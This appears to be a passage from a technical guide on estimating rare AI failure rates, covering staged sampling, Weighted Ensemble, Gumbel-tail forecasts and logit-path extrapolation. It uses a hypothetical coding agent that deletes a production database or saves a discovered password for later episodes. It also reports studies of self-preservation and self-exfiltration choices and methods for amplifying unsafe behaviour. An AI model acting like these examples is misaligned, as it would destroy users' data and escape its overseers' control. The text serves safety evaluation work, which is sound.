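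Multiplying the pass rates of the stages gives the wrong overall rate if a hidden cause links the stages. Suppose one server in 100 has a faulty setting that makes the agent certain to pass all three stages, and the agent can't pass any of them on the other servers. Runs from freshly prepared states pass each stage 1% of the time, which suggests an overall rate of one in a million, but the true rate is one in 100. Restarting from states that the agent reached avoids this error because the saved copies include the faulty setting. Prepared states can also differ from real ones in other ways. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which milestone estimates understated how often agents completed whole tasks.

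The risk over many attempts also depends on how much progress the agent keeps after a failed attempt. If it starts over after every failure, the 40 failed runs imply that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt. If it keeps its progress, the limit is 10 attempts. A coding agent keeps part of its progress when, for example, it writes a discovered password into its notes for the next episode.

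### Failures without warning

The six stages cover only one route to a deletion. Suppose the agent also types the wrong database name in a routine cleanup command in four runs per million. Nothing looks unusual before the command executes, so the score doesn't rise and the tester has no reason to save those runs.

The true failure rate is then five in a million, but the staged test will usually give an estimate of about one in a million, and its calculated error will still be 23%. Only the first 1,000 runs sample ordinary work, and they have a 0.4% chance of containing a sudden deletion. If one does appear, it counts as passing all six stages at once and raises the estimate to about 200 times the true rate. The estimates are therefore right on average, even though nearly all of them are far too low.

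Rare starting situations cause the same problem, because restarting an episode partway through does not change its starting situation. Agent C from the first section always fails in a situation that occurs in one in a million episodes. The first 1,000 runs have only a 0.1% chance of including it.

### Weighted Ensemble

A failure that looks sudden from the outside may still have warning signs inside the model. Weighted Ensemble, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses the model's activations to choose which unfinished outputs deserve more continuations. Chemists and biologists already used the technique to simulate rare molecular events. For a language model, it repeats three steps:

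1. **Extend.** The original model continues each partial output to the next checkpoint. Every output carries a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
2. **Group.** The tester puts outputs that seem equally likely to end in failure into the same group.
3. **Reallocate.** Each group receives about the same number of continuations, however small its total weight. The tester copies some outputs and drops others, then divides the group's weight equally among the outputs that remain in it.

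Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial outputs look dangerous, with a combined weight of 0.01. After reallocation, 500 continuations share that weight, so each carries 0.00002. If 50 of them end in failure, they add 0.001 to the estimated rate. A single failure among the other 500 continuations would add 0.00198, almost twice as much as those 50 together.

The estimate is unbiased no matter how the tester forms the groups, but poor groups make it less precise. Liu and colleagues tested several ways of grouping on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. The failure was a toxic continuation of a story about a girl who finds a huge cabinet. In about a million direct samples, its rate was 1.24 in 100,000. Each Weighted Ensemble run used 14,336 samples. The gain in the table is the number of direct samples needed for the same precision, divided by the number of samples Weighted Ensemble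 used.

| How the outputs were grouped | Gain |
|---|---|
| By activations averaged over all tokens, then by toxicity score | 2.16 |
| By the latest token's activations in two layers, then by toxicity score | 2.02 |
| By the latest token's activations in one layer, then by toxicity score | 1.01 |
| By toxicity score throughout | 0.38 |
| At random | 0.18 |

The toxicity score alone did worse than direct sampling because the first few words of a story reveal little about how it will end. Activations were more informative that early, so the better versions used them first and switched to the score later.

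Even a gain of 2.16 is small compared with the 3,000-fold saving in the six-stage example. The best version estimated a rate of zero in only 2.9% of runs, whereas direct sampling with the same budget would do so about 84% of the time. But the standard deviation of its estimates was larger than the rate itself. The three versions that used activations gave average estimates within 5% of the reference rate, but that rate was itself uncertain by about 28% because it was based on only about 13 toxic stories.

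Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests, using 1,024 samples per estimate. For three examples on the Llama model, the average estimates differed by 14% to 26% from the rates measured with 10,000 direct samples. Those measured rates ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%, which is high enough for direct sampling to work. The tests did not include agents.

Weighted Ensemble has another advantage if the definition of failure later becomes broader. In a second toxic-story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the failure more than six times as common. The versions of Weighted Ensemble that used activations gave new estimates within about 2% of the reference without more sampling. Two importance sampling methods gave estimates about 60% too low because their proposals concentrated on the original failure.

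### Changing the prompt in stages

Staged sampling can also search over inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduced RARETRAP, a subset simulation method. It turns 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt, using the vocabulary of a second model called the surrogate. When a prompt produces a severe result, the method changes the numbers slightly and keeps the new prompt if its result is still beyond the current threshold. It needs only the target model's answers, so it also works on commercial models.

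The failures were answers of at least 20,000 tokens and extremely repetitive text. Length suits staged sampling because every answer has to pass 5,000 tokens before it reaches 20,000. For a database deletion, there may be no similar way to measure how close an agent is to the failure.

RARETRAP's estimates from as few as 200 evaluations, the figure in the paper's abstract, came from ordinary direct sampling. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts (10%) caused the failure, the researchers reported that share and stopped. This happened in 16 of 40 tests on open models. The staged estimates took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations. The lowest staged estimate was a failure rate of 2.33 in 10,000, for answers of at least 6,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

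The prompts are artificial, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not show how common the failures are in deployment. Changing only the surrogate can greatly change the result. One Nemotron model wrote overlong answers to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to an estimated 0.93% of those built with a small Qwen model. The researchers found that the staged estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four setups they checked, but they do not claim that the estimates are accurate for much rarer failures.

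### Learning the score

If nobody can write down a useful score, a tester can try to learn one from examples. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scores each case by how close its internal representation is to those of known failures. On a classifier of handwritten digits, the true error rate under small changes to the images averaged 0.40%. Ordinary subset simulation gave an estimate of 0.96%, while the learned scores gave estimates between 0.40% and 0.41%. The method needs labelled failures to learn from, and a company may have none in which an agent deleted a production database.

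The researchers also applied the method to attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. Their estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and the researchers obtained much lower rates by multiplying these success rates by an assumed share of hostile users. The test therefore did not show that the method can find a one-in-a-million failure.

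If SCARCE's estimates for each stage are not too high on average, its final estimate is guaranteed to exceed 20 times the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. Dividing the final estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. The guarantee does not limit underestimates, so it can't show that an agent is safe.

### Markov-chain sampling

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* describes a method that starts from a finished output, cuts it at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. The method always accepts a rewrite with a more extreme score and sometimes accepts a less extreme one. This produces a Markov chain, a sequence in which each version depends only on the one before it. The researchers ran chains with increasing pressure towards extreme scores and combined the results to recover the original probabilities.

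The researchers studied how often an 8-million-parameter story model would write text that was very hard to read. With roughly the same number of generated tokens, the chains reached far rarer outputs than direct sampling did. But some chains got stuck, including in text that repeated "ru" dozens of times, and the researchers discarded samples when parallel chains gave conflicting results.

The method also needs a score with many possible values. If the score only records whether the database survived, almost every version gets the same score, which can't guide the chain toward failures. The researchers suggest using a smoother substitute, such as a count of words that suggest a dangerous output. The method is harder to apply to agents because cutting an episode at a random point requires restoring its environment to that point.

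### Scoring estimates of zero

Comparing these methods requires a rule for scoring their errors. Common rules that measure relative error give an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu avoid this by adding a tiny constant, ε. For a true rate p and an estimate p̂, their basic penalty is:

penalty = p^(α − 2) · ∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = p̂

The setting α controls how heavily the rule penalizes underestimates. At 1.5, an estimate ten times too low receives about the same penalty as one ten times too high. Above 1.5, the low estimate receives the larger penalty. The table applies two of their settings to a true rate of one in a million.

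| Estimate | Penalty at α = 1.5 | Penalty at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Zero | about 1,070 | about 3 million |

Parulekar and Liu used the rule to compare estimators on the three small models and rare tokens from Wu and Hilton's experiments. One estimator was their own version of multilevel splitting, which works on the model's activations. Its score is the gap between the target token and its strongest competitor, so it can rise well before the model would choose the target. With balanced penalties, this method was the most accurate on two of the models and nearly tied for first on the third, but Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better with α at 2.

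The splitting method also severely underestimated some rates, mainly on hexadecimal text, because it draws artificial activations from a fitted distribution that did not match the real activations closely enough. The researchers could detect these errors only because they had Wu and Hilton's reference rates. A company has no such reference for a one-in-a-million database deletion, so it can check an estimator's accuracy only on failures common enough to measure directly.

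## Extrapolating from failures common enough to count

When failures are too rare to count, a tester can sometimes measure them where they are more common and extrapolate to the rate they want to know. Some methods test a small set of prompts and forecast how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. Others start with a less safe version of the model, which fails often, and track how the failure rate changes as the model gets closer to the original.

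### The most dangerous prompt in a larger set

A test can end without a failure even though some of its prompts were far more dangerous than others. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a set rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. Their forecast, the Gumbel-tail method, has four steps:

1. **Measure.** The tester draws m prompts from the same source as the deployment prompts and estimates the elicitation probability p of each.
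2. **Transform.** Each probability becomes a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. **Fit.** About i/m of all prompts score at least as high as the i-th highest in the sample. For the ten highest scores, the tester plots the logarithm of this share, S, against the score and fits a straight line, log S = aψ + b, by least squares.
4. **Extend.** For a deployment of n prompts, the tester finds the score at which S is 1/n and converts it back into a probability.

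Setting S to 1/n gives:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. The method assumes the Gumbel type, whose upper tail is almost straight on this plot.

Suppose the company measures 1,000 situations for its coding agent. The most dangerous has an elicitation probability of 10⁻³ and the tenth most dangerous 10⁻⁵. Going from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000 shrinks the size of the exponent from 5 to 3, or by 40%. If the ten scores lie on a straight line, each further tenfold step in rarity shrinks it by another 40%.

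| Number of situations | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.08 | 8.3% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.65 | 22% (forecast) |

If the agent ran only once in each test situation, the test would almost certainly contain no deletion. Yet the forecast is that a deployment of a million situations will include one where the agent deletes the database in about a fifth of runs.

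The forecast is the level that one prompt in n exceeds. Even if the line is exactly right, the highest value among n prompts lies above the forecast about 63% of the time, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*. To get a level that the worst of a million situations has only a 5% chance of exceeding, the company would have to extend the line to 19.5 million situations, where it reaches 46%.

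### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues mainly tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers gave these prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two models' untuned base versions. They fitted the line using 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared its forecasts with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

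The table converts their average errors, which they measured on a logarithmic scale, into factors.

| Forecast | Typical error, Gumbel-tail | Typical error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of prompts above a danger threshold | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 19-fold | 333-fold |

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The typical error was 47-fold, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms, but errors of that size matter for a claim about one run in a million. Larger tests made the forecasts more accurate. The typical error was about five times smaller with 1,000 prompts than with 100, and when the researchers used results from 900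 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

Another set of tests covered power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration (a model copying its own weights or other important information elsewhere). The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job, such as legal adviser or sales assistant. With each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions that each had one misaligned option. In one question, the model had to say whether it would rather analyse a government agency's existing policies or create new ones, and choosing to create new ones counted as power-seeking.

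Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. In the cases that matter most, where no tested system prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions might not reflect its behaviour on open-ended tasks.

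For an agent, even the first step is expensive. In most of the misuse tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes one pass through the model. An agent can reach a database deletion through countless different chains of actions, so the tester has to run it repeatedly. Measuring an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 to within about 30% takes 10,000 runs, so 1,000 situations take 10 million. At $6.86 per run, that costs $68.6 million, more than three times the cost of bounding the failure rate at one in a million directly. The tester could reduce the number of runs by dropping situations that soon look safe, or by estimating each probability with importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues did for their paraphrased requests.

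### Why the forecasts miss

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into parts with different causes. The first part arises even when the tail is perfectly straight, because the ten highest scores in a random sample scatter around the true line, and the line fitted to them reaches too high on average. This bias towards over-prediction appears for almost any settings a tester would use in practice, including ten scores and a deployment 100 times larger than the test. It is consistent with the earlier finding that only 34% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts for misuse were too low.

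The second part comes from curvature. The forecast is too high if the scores thin out faster towards the top than a straight line implies, and it tends to be too low if they thin out more slowly.

The third is the most dangerous, because it comes from a kind of failure missing from the test set. Suppose one situation in 10,000 involves a reset access log, which leads the agent to delete the production database half the time. A test of 1,000 situations has a 90% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 100,000 contains about ten. The tested situations could lie exactly on the line in the earlier example and give a forecast of 8.3%, when the true maximum is at least 50%. A closer fit to the ten highest scores would not reveal the error.

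Forecasts were also too low for prompts that nobody had designed to cause under-prediction. Schwarzer and Niekum used 85,601 real ChatGPT prompts marked as toxic from the WildChat collection to measure the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, using 44 prompts for each forecast. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true maximum was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict.

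Forecasts can also go from too low to too high as the test gets larger. Another WildChat measure was the probability that the next word belonged to a list of harmful openings. Forecasts of it for a set ten times larger were too low on average when they came from 1,000 prompts, slightly too high from 5,000 and much too high from 25,000. A tester therefore can't treat the usual over-prediction as a safety margin.

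Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. They tried this on a game in which the model must keep a password secret and a few rare prompts are especially good at extracting it. The training cut Qwen3-0.6B's squared forecast error about 60-fold and also made the worst leaks far less likely. In their first attempts with real prompts, the forecasts improved but the models had stopped working, and most of the replies they checked consisted of asterisks. A gentler version of the training cut the squared error about threefold, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

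Fitting a straight line causes similar problems when testers extrapolate over repeated attempts at the same prompts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) examines forecasts of how many prompts will succeed at least once in k attempts. A common method fits a line to the results for small k on logarithmic axes. But the points all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much less certain than others. The curve may also be the sum of two trends, one that dominates at small k and another that dominates at large k. If the test ends before the second trend is visible, the line follows the first and gives the wrong forecast for large k.

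Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta-binomial model, the kind Kaur prefers for repeated prompts. Their forecasts were more accurate than those from the fitted line, but they also depend on an assumed shape for the distribution of failure rates across prompts, which may miss a small group of dangerous prompts.

### Following the failure rate between two models

The other kind of extrapolation keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model. Logit path extrapolation, which Reichherzer and colleagues credit to Pernice and Aranguri (2026), needs a less safe variant of the model under test. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before the software converts them into probabilities. At every token, the tester mixes the two models' logits:

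mixed logits = α · original + (1 − α) · less safe

At α = 0 the mixture is the less safe model, and at α = 1 it is the original. Once the failure rate is well below 100%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. The tester measures the rate at several values of α where failures are common enough to count, fits a line and extends it to α = 1.

Suppose the coding agent's mixture deletes the database in 10 of 100 runs at α = 0.5 and in 1 of 100 at α = 0.6. The rate falls tenfold with each step of 0.1, so the forecast for the original agent, five steps from α = 0.5, is one in a million. With one more deletion in the second test, the rate would fall only fivefold per step, and the forecast would be one in 31,000, about 32 times higher. Real applications use more mixtures, which reduces this sensitivity, but an error in the slope still affects the forecast more the further the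 mixtures are from the original agent.

The first experiment used Qwen 3 4B and a variant with the internal direction associated with refusing removed. It used only those requests, from a standard set of 200 harmful ones, that the original model had refused in all 100 attempts. Some of these still produced a harmful answer at least once in 100,000 runs, and others never did. Logit path extrapolation separated the two groups better than importance sampling did, and as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs.

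This tests ranking, and a method can rank dangerous requests above safe ones even if all its estimated rates are ten times too low. The 30-fold saving therefore does not carry over to measuring a rate, let alone bounding it. The straight line is also only an observed pattern and might not hold for other models or kinds of failure.

Another objection is that the two models may fail in different ways. Suppose the failure is insulting the user. The original model calls someone a "numbskull" once in a million answers and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. The less safe variant often uses "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". As the tester mixes in more of the variant, "numbskull" becomes common and "buffoon" does not, so extending the fitted line back to the original model gives an estimate of one insult in a million, when the true rate is eleven in a million. The curve would flatten only close to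 the original model, where failures are too rare for the tester to measure.

Importance sampling has the same weakness, as the earlier example of the cleanup script and the wrong database name showed.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Reichherzer and colleagues developed a related method, ALE (Amplify, Locate, Estimate), for measuring how much safety training has reduced a failure. It compares the model before and after the training, then reverses the change and exaggerates it. For a possible next token u:

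log p_α(u) = log p_before(u) + α · [log p_before(u) − log p_after(u)] − log Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the model before training. Higher values push the model further in the unsafe direction until failures are common.

The tester then has to choose which values of α to measure at. If α is too low, few runs fail, and if it is too high, nearly every run fails and the curve flattens. Logit path extrapolation finds a suitable range by grading runs at many values of α. ALE avoids this grading by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the amplified model's outputs have moved from those of the model before training, which the tester can compute from token probabilities alone.

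Reichherzer and colleagues turn the divergence into a rough failure rate by assuming that amplification changes only how often the model fails, not what its outputs otherwise look like. Because this is not exactly true, they use the rough rate only to choose an amplification setting. They look for a range of settings where the logarithm of the rough rate rises in a straight line, and measure at the upper end of that range, where failures are most frequent but the curve has not begun to flatten.

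ALE also needs only one setting to find the slope. The total failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs. Differentiating this sum and dividing by the total gives:

slope of log P = average, over sampled failures, of the slope of log p_α(y)

Here P is the failure rate and y is one failing output. For each observed failure, the tester can use the two models' token probabilities to calculate a slope, which is how quickly that output's probability changes with α. The average of these slopes is the slope of the line.

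In the main example, the secret-token task described earlier, the scan selected α = 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 runs (12%) failed. The trained model is 5.5 units away, so if the slope at α = 4.5 were 1.5, its forecast failure rate would be 0.12 × e^(−5.5 × 1.5), or about one in 32,000. With a slope of 1.7, it would be about one in 95,000.

The researchers compared ALE's estimates of 41 failure rates with direct counts, 29 from short expressions and 12 from complete functions in a security benchmark. In 37 cases, the estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts, for rates down to about one in 100,000. Each estimate used 1,024 graded runs, while the direct counts for the rarest failures took 100,000 runs or more. With the same amount of grading, ALE was typically off by a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for a line fitted to four settings.

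The next table shows four of the results for functions. The last column is the share of directly counted failures whose code also appeared among the amplified model's failures.

| Task | Direct rate per 100,000 | ALE estimate ÷ direct rate | Importance sampling ÷ direct rate | Failures reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later version | 12 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| Reading a data file | 8 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
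| Key length | 9 | 1.86 | 0.80 | 94% |
| Encryption, earlier version | 390 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |

Importance sampling used the same runs as ALE, with each failure reweighted to its probability in the target model. It was usually accurate when amplification had reproduced the right failures, but could be far too low otherwise. ALE was less sensitive to missing failures but still underestimated the data-file rate eightfold. All the failures counted directly in that task were programs that used a safe file reader but mishandled an error, a kind of failure that amplification rarely produced. A large gap between the two estimates is a sign of a problem, but both methods can miss the same failures.

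The accuracy of the estimates also depends on the choice of setting. In a separate test, measuring one unit of α higher left only 6 of 35 estimates within a factor of three. To guard against this, ALE gives no estimate if more than half the amplified runs fail. The researchers added this rule after seeing a case where ALE would have overestimated two rates by factors of 11 and 71, so that case is not independent evidence for the rule.

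All the tests used one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. ALE also requires the token probabilities of both models, which an outside tester with ordinary API access usually can't get.

### A forecast is not a bound

If its conditions hold, the rule of three gives a wrong 95% bound in at most 5% of tests, whatever the true failure rate. None of these extrapolations has that property, because they also assume that a trend continues into a range where the tester has no measurements. The data used to fit the trend can't confirm that assumption.

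For ALE, Reichherzer and colleagues give a formula that shows what a guarantee would require. The error in the logarithm of the estimated rate is at most:

error in the measured log rate + d × error in the slope + C · d²/2

Here d is the distance from the measured setting to the target, and C is the greatest curvature between them. More runs shrink the first two terms but not the third. In the example with a distance of 5.5, a curvature of only 0.1 could make the estimate 4.5 times too high or too low. The tester can estimate the curvature at the measured setting but not along the rest of the path.

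Error bars around a fitted line usually don't account for kinds of failure that are missing from the sample. For the data-file task, the upper end of ALE's 95% interval was only about a quarter of the direct rate. That interval accounted only for chance in the sampled failures.

A good record does not provide the guarantee either. Even if the 41 comparisons were a random sample of future uses, four misses would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 21% of estimates being wrong by more than a factor of three. The sample was not random, because the researchers picked the benchmark tasks by hand and included only rates high enough to produce at least five failures in the direct count.

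A developer can test a trend by predicting results that were not used to fit it. For forecasts across prompts, the developer fits the line to 1,000 situations, predicts the maximum for another 100,000, and repeats the comparison with different random splits. The number of scores and the acceptable error should be chosen beforehand. Passing the test supports extending the trend a hundredfold for that behaviour, but the test cannot detect a dangerous situation that is missing from all the records.

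For a path between models, the developer can check the extrapolation by counting failures at mixtures closer to the original than those used in the fit. If the line predicts one failure in 1,000 at some mixture, 10,000 runs should contain about ten failures and would cost $68,600 at $6.86 each. Thirty failures would be strong evidence that the curve is flattening and that the forecast for the original is too low. Checking a predicted rate of one in 10,000 the same way would take 100,000 runs and cost $686,000.

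The most relevant check is to test the original agent. Suppose the forecast is one deletion in a million runs and the company can do 300,000 runs. If the forecast is right, there is only a 3.7% chance of two or more deletions, so seeing two would be good reason to reject it. Seeing none would be weaker evidence in its favour, because an agent with three times the forecast deletion rate would also get through 300,000 runs without a deletion 41% of the time. After 300,000 runs with no deletions, the company could report a forecast of one in a million, but the 95% upper bound from those runs would be one in 100,000.
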